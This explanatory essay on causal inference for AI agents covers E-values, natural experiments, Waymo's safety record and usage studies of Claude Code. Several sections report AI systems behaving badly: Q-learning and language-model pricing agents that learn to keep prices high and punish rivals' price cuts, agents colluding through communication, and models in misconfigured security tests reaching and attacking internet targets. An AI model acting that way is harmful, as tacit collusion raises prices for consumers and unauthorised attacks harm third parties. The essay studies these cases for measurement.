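An analyst who assumes nothing about hidden causes has only Manski's ranges, which are often too wide to be useful. Sensitivity analysis instead asks how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced a popular measure, the E-value. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula for a risk ratio RR, meaning the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other:

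E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Suppose the logs show that agents delete a wrong file in 2% of runs where users let them work without approval, and in 1% of runs where users approve each action. The risk ratio is 2, so the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. To explain the whole difference, a hidden factor would have to be linked to both unapproved work and wrong deletions by risk ratios of at least 3.4 each, beyond anything the analyst has already adjusted for. If one link is weaker, the other must be stronger. A factor that is u times as common in one group and multiplies the risk by v can produce a ratio of at most uv / (u + v − 1) by itself, which is 2 when both are 3.4.

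Whether an E-value of 3.4 is reassuring depends on the hidden causes we have reason to expect. In the invented coding company, hard tasks were four times as common for the stronger agent, and they multiplied the failure rate by six for one agent and by eight for the other. Task difficulty could easily produce a risk ratio of 2 between equally good agents. *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* warns that it is hard to say what counts as a large E-value, and its researchers developed a way to benchmark it. For agents, an obvious benchmark would be the strongest confounder the company has measured.

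Negative controls test for hidden causes more directly. The analyst looks for an effect where none can exist. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study of flu vaccination in older people. Vaccinated people went to hospital less often during the flu season, but the difference was virtually the same before the season, when the vaccine had no flu to prevent. Healthier people were probably more likely to get vaccinated.

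The coding company could check how many of a project's automatic tests were already failing before the agent started. The agent can't have caused those failures, so if projects given to the stronger agent had more of them, that would suggest the engineers were giving it harder work. The check is useful only if the hidden cause that worries the analyst also affects these earlier failures, as *Negative controls and how to use them* requires. Even then, a clean result doesn't rule out confounding. The same paper points out that two biases may cancel out, and that a suspicious result may come from a different fault, such as measurement error.

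### What happened when researchers checked against experiments

The best way to test these methods is to use them on a question that a randomised trial has already answered. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with an American programme that gave people with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of supervised work. The organisers had chosen participants at random from the applicants, so he could compare them with a control group. He found that the programme had raised men's yearly earnings by $886.

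LaLonde then replaced the control group with 2,490 men from a national survey, as an analyst without a trial would have had to do. The programme now appeared to lower participants' earnings by $15,578 a year. Before the programme, the men in the survey had been earning about $19,000 and the participants about $3,000, so the comparison mostly reflected differences between the groups that already existed. After LaLonde adjusted for all the recorded differences, including earlier earnings, the programme still appeared to lower participants' earnings by $1,228.

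Methods have improved since. Imbens and Xu applied nine ways of adjusting for recorded differences, from plain regression to machine learning, to a part of the data that includes an extra year of earnings. For that part, the trial showed a gain of $1,794. With one survey as the comparison group, every method estimated a gain, and several estimates were close to the trial's result. The estimates agreed even more closely after Imbens and Xu removed people who had no counterpart in the other group. When they used a different survey and again removed such people, every method estimated a loss, while the corresponding part of the trial showed a gain of $306 that could have been due to chance.

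As a negative control, Imbens and Xu used each method to estimate the programme's effect on earnings in 1975, before it had started. With both surveys, every method estimated a large loss. They conclude that good overlap makes the methods agree with one another, but that this agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right. They consider results much more credible when a negative control shows no clear effect, as in a study of lottery winners with six years of earlier earnings data.

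Estimates from a technology company's logs can also be far off, even though the logs are much larger than a survey from the 1970s. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) checked such estimates against 15 randomised advertising experiments on Facebook, covering 500 million observations. To make the estimates, they ignored the control groups and compared users who had seen an advertisement with similar users who hadn't. In half of the studies, the estimated increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three, whichever method they used.

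*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the exercise with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user. It tested matching, which compares users who were equally likely to see the advertisement, and double machine learning, a newer method related to the doubly robust method. The table gives the median increase in user actions caused by the advertisements.

| Outcome | Randomised experiments | Double machine learning | Matching |
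|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

An advertiser who relied on the better of the two methods would think that advertisements raised purchases almost five times as much as they did. The researchers blame the data more than the methods. Facebook's system shows an advertisement to the people it predicts will respond, using details of each auction that the company doesn't normally keep. In the earlier study, the researchers calculated that, for some campaigns, the missing data would have to explain more than everything they had recorded about the users combined to account for the error.

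Agent logs carry the same risk, because agents aren't assigned to tasks at random either. But many companies use a router, a program that decides which model gets each request. A company that owns its router has one advantage over Facebook's advertisers, because it can record the router's inputs and the probabilities it assigned, making the choice of model as well documented as the agent's own choices. It can't record these when a user picks a model from a menu. Any company that has run even one randomised trial of its agents can test its estimates as LaLonde did, by hiding the control group, estimating the effect from the remaining logs, and comparing the answer with the trial's result.

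### 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) mixes description with causal explanation. It covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model rated each transcript for the user's expertise at the task, from novice to expert, and for whether the session had succeeded. "Verified success" required hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved code. Novices' sessions reached it 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate and more expert users.

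Much of the study consists of counts. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months, and users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Confounding does not bias these counts, although the language model may have misread some transcripts.

The study goes further and concludes that success "is determined by how well a person understands the problem". If that is right, teaching people more about their field should make their agents succeed more often. Anthropic compared sessions matched on kind of work, subject, month, estimated value and broad type of occupation, but says this only partially addresses the worry that experts differ in other ways.

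The success rates differ by a ratio of 1.9 to 2.2, which gives E-values of about 3.1 to 3.8. A well-kept project might be a confounder of that strength. Good tests let a user tell the agent exactly what to check, which counts as a sign of expertise in the rating, and passing tests also count as evidence of success. On a looser measure that includes partial success, the rates are 77% against 91% or 92%, so differences in testing probably don't explain the whole gap. The ratio on this measure is only 1.2, with an E-value of 1.7, but the same figures give a ratio of about 2.7 for failures, with an E-value of nearly 5. This is a good reason not to rely on the E-value alone.

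A more serious problem is that both ratings come from the same transcript. The expertise rating depends partly on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user. If a session goes badly for a reason unrelated to the user's expertise, the failure may make the user look like a novice, and an E-value does not account for this reverse causation.

Anthropic could reduce the problem with the logs it already has. It could rate expertise from the user's first message alone, before the agent has done anything, and judge success from the saved code. It could also compare each person's results across tasks, since an accountant may be an expert on tax rules and a novice at web design. The study doesn't establish that understanding a task doubles the rate of success, though it very likely helps at least a little.

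Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it work without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Anthropic suggests that trust builds up with experience. But people who disliked handing over control may have stopped using Claude Code long before their 750th session, which would raise the percentage even if nobody became more trusting. Following the same people from their first session would show whether individual users changed. Anthropic adds that the product asks for approval by default, so some of the rise may come from users who eventually changed the setting.

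The study's counts may be more useful to a safety analyst than its trends, because the analyst can use them to weight sandbox results by how often each kind of action occurs in real use. Anthropic found that about 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a sandbox showed that an agent gets 5% of such actions wrong, that would imply about 400 irreversible mistakes per million actions. However, the sample includes an unknown number of tests, because Anthropic often can't tell whether a customer's agent is doing real work.

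## What do natural experiments show about agents in markets?

When companies choose their own agents, their reasons can distort any comparison between agents, and logs rarely record those reasons. Sometimes an outside event determines which agent a company uses. If the event is unrelated to the outcome being studied, it creates a natural experiment, which the analyst can treat much like a randomised trial.

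Several kinds of event could serve this purpose for AI agents.

| Event | Comparison it allows | What could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered release of a new version | Places that have it, against places still waiting | The developer may start where it expects the best results |
| Forced version change, when a developer retires a model | Users of the retired model, against users of other models | Users may see the date coming and leave early |
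| Outage | Hours or places without the agent, against those with it | Heavy demand may have caused the outage |
| Regional ban | Places on either side of the border | The ban may follow an incident that also changed people's behaviour |

An outage caused by a data-centre fire is more useful than one caused by a rush of Christmas orders, because the fire is unrelated to demand. Forced version changes are common and can alter an agent considerably. If one changed the page position a shopping agent selects most often on a real site, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the mock shop, some sellers would gain orders overnight for a reason unrelated to their products.

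### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a developer retires a model on 1 June. Shops whose pricing agents ran on it have to move to its successor, while shops that use another developer's model keep using it. The table shows the average profit margins of both groups.

| | May | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops forced to switch | 20% | 23% | +3 points |
| Other shops | 19% | 21% | +2 points |

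Comparing the two groups in June would mix the effect of the new model with differences that already existed in May. Comparing May with June among the shops that switched would mix it with everything else that happened in June, such as good weather. The difference-in-differences method subtracts one change from the other:

effect = (23 − 20) − (21 − 19) = 1 point

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the event both groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Analysts can't verify this assumption, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the first group without the switch, but they can check whether the groups moved together in earlier months. If the first group had already been gaining a point on the second every month since January, the extra point in June is probably not due to the new model. Analysts can also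 use products whose prices the agent doesn't set as a negative control.

These checks can't rule out a second event in June that affected only one group. Adding more shops wouldn't help, because the new shops in that group would be exposed to the same event. A staggered release is better because it happens on several dates, and an unrelated event is unlikely to follow the same schedule. The analyst should then compare each new region only with regions still waiting for the release, because the effect in earlier regions may still be growing.

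Recent German petrol prices illustrate how a second event can make a comparison misleading. A package of fuel measures took effect on 1 April 2026. The Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE) and the research institute ZEW Mannheim compared about 15,000 stations over the two weeks before and after. Margins on petrol rose by about six cents a litre, and small chains and independents raised theirs more sharply than large chains did. If many large chains had also installed new pricing software that week, a comparison of stations with and without the software would have suggested that it held margins down, even though the difference arose because the new rules affected small firms differently.

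### Instrumental variables

Often an event encourages people to use an agent but leaves the choice to them. Suppose a web-hosting company offers a free pricing agent to every shop whose contract comes up for renewal in June. Half of those shops use the agent, compared with 10% of the others. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because keener shopkeepers are more likely to accept. Comparing shops by renewal date avoids this problem, because the date has nothing to do with keenness.

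The analyst therefore compares all the shops that received the offer with all those that didn't, including the shops that ignored it. If their average margins are 20.8% and 20.0%, the offer raised margins by 0.8 points. Since it changed what only 40% of shops did, the effect of the agent on those shops is

effect = (20.8 − 20.0) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 2 points

The renewal date is the instrument, a variable that influences the supposed cause and is related to the outcome only through it. The analyst can check the first condition by counting how many shops took up the offer. The second is harder to check. If renewing also gave a shop a faster website, the estimate of the agent's effect would wrongly include sales that the website brought in. Possible negative controls are margins before June and the margins of shops that can't use the agent because their prices are fixed by law. The method also assumes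 that the offer didn't discourage any shop from using an agent. The 2-point gain applies only to shops that used an agent because of the offer, and shops that would have used one anyway might gain more or less.

### Simulated sellers that learned to punish price cuts

Economists have used simulation, replay and a natural experiment to study whether pricing algorithms raise prices by learning not to compete. Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms, so if software keeps prices high without such an agreement, there may be nothing to prosecute.

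*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market with two sellers. Each unit cost 1 to make. Two firms that cared only about today's profit would each charge about 1.47, the competitive price, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92.

Each seller was a Q-learning program, which keeps a table of how well each price has worked in each situation. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 combinations of the two sellers' last prices and 15 choices in each, so the table has 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updates one of them:

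new value = (1 − α) · old value + α · (profit + δ · best value in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. The program picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest value. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. The programs ended up between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings.

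High prices alone don't show that the programs had learned not to compete, because they may have failed to find a better price. To test this, the researchers waited until prices had settled, forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and then let both continue. The other program responded by cutting its own price, which economists call punishment. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, it dropped to about 1.54 on average. In most cases prices were back at their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases once the price war that followed was included, so the punishment made undercutting unprofitable.

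Two further tests support this explanation. Programs with no memory of past prices can't punish competitors, and their profits were barely above the competitive level. Programs that gave little weight to future profits had little to lose from punishment, and with δ at 0.35 the profit gain fell to 16%. Up to 12 of those 16 percentage points could come from the coarse grid of prices. If the high prices had been a mistake, there would be no obvious reason for them to disappear only where punishment can't work.

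The most serious objection is that the programs learn too slowly. With middling settings, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. If a period lasted five minutes, that would be about eight years, and a real firm would probably have switched the software off before then. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before prices settle, and that firms could train their software in advance. When they tested advance training by giving trained programs new opponents, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time. Training in advance helps, but each pair still has to learn to coordinate. Coordination was also harder with more sellers, and the profit gain was 64% with three and 56% with four.

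### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put language models in the same kind of market for 300 periods at a time. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, and wrote plans for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention cooperation or identify the competitor.

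The researchers ran GPT-4 21 times with each of two prompts. The first repeated that profit was the main goal. The second encouraged riskier experiments and included the information that pricing below a competitor usually sells more units. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to clearly higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. The second led to an average price of 1.69 and a profit gain of about 55% on the scale used by Calvano and colleagues. The difference wasn't due to the information about pricing below a competitor, because agents given the first prompt also stated it correctly when asked.

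The effect of a prompt can be hard to predict. An instruction to prefer earlier profits should make undercutting more attractive, but when Fish and colleagues added one to the second prompt, the average price stayed at 1.69 and the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. A shopkeeper could therefore raise prices through the wording of a prompt without meaning to. Asking the model wouldn't necessarily reveal the risk, since GPT-4 said it would not help a user collude.

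Fish and colleagues used a form of replay to find out why prices stayed high. They returned to an early period in a finished run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and recorded the next price. On average, it was 0.039 higher than in the original run. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, and erased the notes in the same way, the price was 0.038 lower. Erasing the notes cannot explain both results, so the content of the plan affected the price. Both effects are small compared with the 0.45 difference between the competitive and monopoly prices, so fear of a price war may be only part of the explanation, although small changes could add up over many periods.

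The evidence of punishment is weaker than for Q-learning. A rival's price cut of 10 cents was followed in the next period by an agent's own cut of about 1 cent with the first prompt and about 0.2 cents with the second. These figures come from ordinary play, where both agents may be reacting to the same earlier prices. Forcing one agent to cut its price would be a better test.

Fish and colleagues also gave the two sellers different prompts. The agent with the first prompt charged more but earned less than the agent with the second. A firm whose rival uses the first prompt would therefore gain by choosing the second, so the highest prices might not last if firms can experiment with their prompts. Prices were still above the competitive level in these mixed markets.

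The researchers found similar results with a newer model when they repeated the experiment in February 2026. With GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, the average price was 1.79 and the profit gain was about 43%. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language-model agents in a simulated market with several products also avoided competing, by dividing the products between them. Fish and colleagues also cite an experiment by Andon Labs in which agents used communication to collude.

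The objection about learning time does not apply to language models, but the other doubts about simulation do. The simulated market has two sellers, no new entrants and a demand curve that the experimenters chose. That curve limits how far prices can rise, because even a monopolist could only about double the margin. A simulation can therefore show that an agent will keep prices high, but it can't predict how much prices would rise in a real market.

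### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and Germany publishes detailed records of station prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the paper, summarise its method and results in a shorter article with the same main title.

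No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from behaviour. For each station, they looked for sudden changes in four things:

- how many times a day it changed its price
- how quickly it responded to rivals' price changes
- how strongly its price followed the price of crude oil
- how strongly its price followed the local weather

They found the week with the sharpest change in each, and counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified.

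The stations that adopted the software weren't a random sample. A station might buy it because a new competitor was reducing its margins, which would make the software look harmful to profits. The researchers therefore based their instrument on decisions by the brand's headquarters. Headquarters may help stations pay for new technology, and it probably doesn't base that decision on conditions at one station. Its decisions weren't public either, so the researchers used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy.

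By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15%. The average matters less than where the increase occurred.

| Local market | Effect of adoption on margins |
|---|---|
| One station, with no local rival | No increase |
| Two or three stations, only some of which adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all of which adopt | Up almost 40%, compared with markets where none adopt |

Stations without rivals did not gain, which suggests the software affected competition. If it had raised margins only by predicting demand better, those stations should have gained too. In markets where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to cut their prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a rise. This resembles the punishment that Calvano and colleagues provoked in their simulation, although a simple policy of matching any lower price would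 produce the same pattern.

### How far can the petrol study be trusted?

The first doubt is whether the researchers correctly identified the stations that had adopted the software. Every station has a week of sharpest change for each behaviour, even if it never bought any software, so for some of the apparent adopters these weeks probably coincided by chance. But chance coincidences would be spread across the whole period, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was becoming widely available.

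One of the four signs of adoption is a faster response to rivals. The researchers may therefore have classed as adopters stations that had started matching price cuts quickly for some other reason, and then found that adopters match price cuts quickly. This weakens the evidence for the finding about immediate cuts. The finding about margins is less affected, because the researchers measured margins separately.

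The instrument is also questionable because a headquarters that pays for software might introduce a loyalty card or a new pricing strategy at the same time. Most such changes should also affect stations without rivals, but margins didn't rise there. A brand might have decided to compete less aggressively, which would matter only where it had rivals, but it's less clear why that would raise margins only once every competitor had also adopted the software.

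The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern. In an earlier working paper, Assad and the same colleagues estimated a 9% increase overall and a 28% increase in two-station markets where both stations adopted. In the later version, the estimates were about 15% and almost 40%. The 28% figure isn't quite comparable with the 40% figure, which includes markets with three stations. No increase appeared in either version when only one of two stations adopted.

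The largest remaining gap in the evidence is which software each station used, which Clark and Ershov acknowledge they couldn't see. Harrington (2024) writes that software from one company, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. If competing stations used the same supplier, its design might have kept prices up without any program learning to do so through experience.

High prices can also arise without learning or punishment. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, describe a model in which simple rules that respond to rivals' prices raise prices even though every firm is competing. Software can set prices too high by mistake if it ignores competitors when it estimates demand, because it may then underestimate how many customers a higher price would drive away. The title of *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) refers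 to an error of this kind.

Pricing software does not always raise prices. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, describes evidence that landlords' software makes rents more responsive to the market, which can lower rents in a downturn. In some models, better forecasts also tempt firms to undercut a cartel when they expect high demand.

Calvano and colleagues could force a price cut and observe the punishment that followed, but only in a simulated market. Assad and colleagues measured real margins but couldn't intervene or inspect the software. Together, the studies make it likely that pricing software weakened competition between German petrol stations, although they don't show that the software learned to do so.

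Experiments could test whether pricing algorithms punish rivals' price cuts. Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities can demand a firm's pricing algorithm and run it in a simulated copy of its industry, which they could never do with a human manager. Authorities could then force a price cut and look for punishment, provided that the simulated market had passed the checks that any digital twin needs. A petrol chain could also test live rivals by cutting its price by two cents at random hours and recording their responses. If the rivals' software responded only to cuts that took customers from them, and then kept prices low for a while, that would be hard to explain as an error in estimating demand.

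### Field evidence on newer agents

Language models have begun to set real prices. Fish and colleagues report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. They also cite Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That finding covers AI pricing in general, not just language models, and on its own it doesn't show that the software caused the faster growth. Fast-growing firms with loyal customers might adopt AI early and raise their markups anyway.

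A forced version change could provide better evidence. If a developer retired a model that many online sellers used for pricing, and its successor was less likely to avoid price wars, the analyst could compare markets where all, some or none of the sellers had used the retired model. If the old model had been keeping prices up in the way the petrol study suggests, margins should fall after the switch mainly where every seller had used it. The analyst could replay the sellers' actual prompts through both models beforehand to predict which way prices should move.

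The analyst would need to know which sellers used which model. The developer has that information, so nobody would have to infer it from sudden changes in prices. The analyst would also need the prompts, because in the experiments by Fish and colleagues a few words in the prompt made a large difference to the price. Those would be harder to obtain, since sellers have commercial reasons to keep them secret.

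## How can anyone show that serious harm is rare?

A developer who wants to show that an agent rarely causes serious harm may have no harmful outcomes to count. A study of petrol station pricing software, by comparison, has plenty of outcomes because stations change their prices several times a day. An agent that has worked for a year without a disaster might never cause one, or might cause one every two years on average. A short calculation gives an upper limit on the rate, but only under assumptions that often don't hold for AI agents.

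### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has the same small probability p of causing serious harm in every task, and the tasks are independent. The probability that it completes n tasks without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, the analyst sets this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

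p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 harmless tasks, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the rate of serious harm is below about 1 in 1,000. If the rate were higher, a run of 3,000 tasks without harm would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applies the same formula to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a company would need 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

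That is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies. A single death raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and the distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring such a death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a company would need to drive them more than 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating it. They concluded that nobody could prove the cars safe by test driving before release, and that some uncertainty would remain even with simulations and other methods.

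The rule also requires every trial to involve the same system in the same conditions. Miles driven before a software update are evidence about a slightly different system, and miles in dry weather are poor evidence about snow. The trials must also be independent. If 100 cars pass the same junction with the same software on the same morning, they may all succeed or fail for the same reason, so the analyst has learned little more than from one car.

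### Waymo's record on city streets

The most developed attempt to meet these conditions has been made with driverless cars. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The table includes counts calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

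| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Injury in a crash between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear crash | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The middle column takes more work to calculate than the Waymo column. The company starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for the places where it operates, keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that crashes after 100 miles has done no worse than either of them,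 but it would look twice as dangerous if its record were compared with one crash per 200 miles.

American drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report all of its own, so the company raises the human injury crash rate to compensate. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower, rather than 82%.

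The last adjustment is for place. Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 in the centre, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs, so they average 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving in the centre, the fair comparison is with a human rate of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 6, or 4.8. This is the adjustment formula from the maze, with parts of a city in place of floors, and it removes only confounding by area.

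Time of day remains a confounder. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the hour. The comparison understates the cars' safety if they do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, and overstates it if they do a smaller share. The cars are also newer than most. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles compared them with recent models only, and the reduction in injury claims barely changed, from 92% to 90%. Some of Waymo's cars drive with nobody inside to injure, but airbags go off in empty cars too, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

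The human injury rate is 5.6 times Waymo's, which gives an E-value of about 10.7, so a hidden confounder would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap. Driving hours are unlikely to have that large an effect. The E-value doesn't account for errors in the crash data.

The benchmark also includes people who drive drunk, tired or while looking at a phone. Including them is right for estimating how the number of injuries in a city changes when robotaxis replace average driving. But a sober, attentive driver deciding whether to take a Waymo would want a comparison with other sober, attentive drivers, and Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate their crash rate.

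### Who has checked the figures?

Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and the company releases its data for others to reanalyse. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The IIHS researchers read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged that a typical person would have reported about 22% of them to the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

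The injury figure is close to Waymo's, which is reassuring because IIHS used a different method. But the check was only partly independent, because the companies supplied both the crash reports and the mileage. There were 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The analysis used 64 driverless Waymo crashes in total, so the figures for single cities are uncertain.

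IIHS warns that the present reporting system is too weak to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for its competitors.

### What can be said about deaths?

Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody has died. Waymo's total is close, at 271 million, but Waymo doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries, because it considers its mileage too low to detect a significant difference.

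The combined category, which contains about three crashes, still allows a rough calculation. If none of them was fatal, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, almost the same as the national death rate in 2013. If all three were fatal, the limit is about 2.9. So even in the best case, the mileage alone would show only that Waymo's cars are probably no deadlier than average American driving, which includes freeways and country roads.

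The 95% reduction in serious injuries is a reason to expect fewer deaths too, since the same kinds of crash cause both. This inference depends on the software having no rare fault that tends to kill people outright.

Simulation can add some evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own car in place of one of the drivers. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is similar to replaying an incident with one thing changed, and it uses fatal crashes that have already happened instead of waiting for new ones.

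Like any simulated test, running driving software through crashes that human drivers had depends on the accuracy of the simulator. These crashes can help estimate how many deaths the software would prevent. Even with a perfect simulator, though, they can't be used to estimate how many deaths it would cause in situations that people handle easily, such as driving near a row of traffic cones that software might mistake for a lane.

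### The closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in late 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the American road-safety regulator, a Waymo car drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more did something similar on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips, updated the software and began to resume the trips on 25 June. By 29 June, every driverless car had the update.

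On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company also recalled the software on all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. When Waymo announced the recall, it was still working on a remedy for closed lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

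The 82% figure is consistent with this, because it excludes freeways and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes. The regulator called the driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of what could have happened to the people working there. A fleet can have a very good injury record and still do something dangerous that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

The episode does show that a good record may reveal little about a new situation. The overlap condition described for sandboxes fails here, because hundreds of millions of miles on city streets include few or no closed freeway lanes. The number of closures the cars had encountered would be more relevant than the number of miles.

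Suppose that after the June update the cars had met 300 closures and entered none. By the rule of three, they might still enter up to 1% of closures. If the fleet met 20 different closures a day, it might then enter one as often as once every five days. The clusters of five and seven cars also suggest that a closure that confuses one car is likely to confuse the next. If so, 300 cars passing the same closure are closer to one trial than to 300.

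Waymo's handling of school buses raises the same doubt about updates. In late 2025, the company changed its software to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. According to Claims Journal, the regulator is now investigating whether the change failed, since most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Software agents have no agreed measure of exposure comparable to miles driven, and there is no equivalent of police crash reports for how often human office workers make mistakes such as deleting the wrong account. Developers do have very large numbers of transcripts.

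In July, Anthropic disclosed three of the cyber incidents of 2026 after searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed its models could have reached the internet. To save time, it had used an AI agent to find the transcripts, and the agent had missed some. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident among the missed transcripts.

It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

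Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one per 120 million, but most of those transcripts probably came from runs in which the agent had no internet connection and so couldn't have attacked anyone online. In the July search, three incidents in 141,000 transcripts would be one in 47,000, a rate about 2,600 times as high. Neither rate measures the risk from customers' use of the model, because the incidents happened in tests where it had instructions to attack and ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

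The four incidents aren't independent either, because one outside partner built all of the misconfigured tests. There would probably have been no incidents if that partner had configured them correctly, and there might have been dozens if other partners had made the same mistake. So the rate depends as much on how often people misconfigure tests as on how the models behave.

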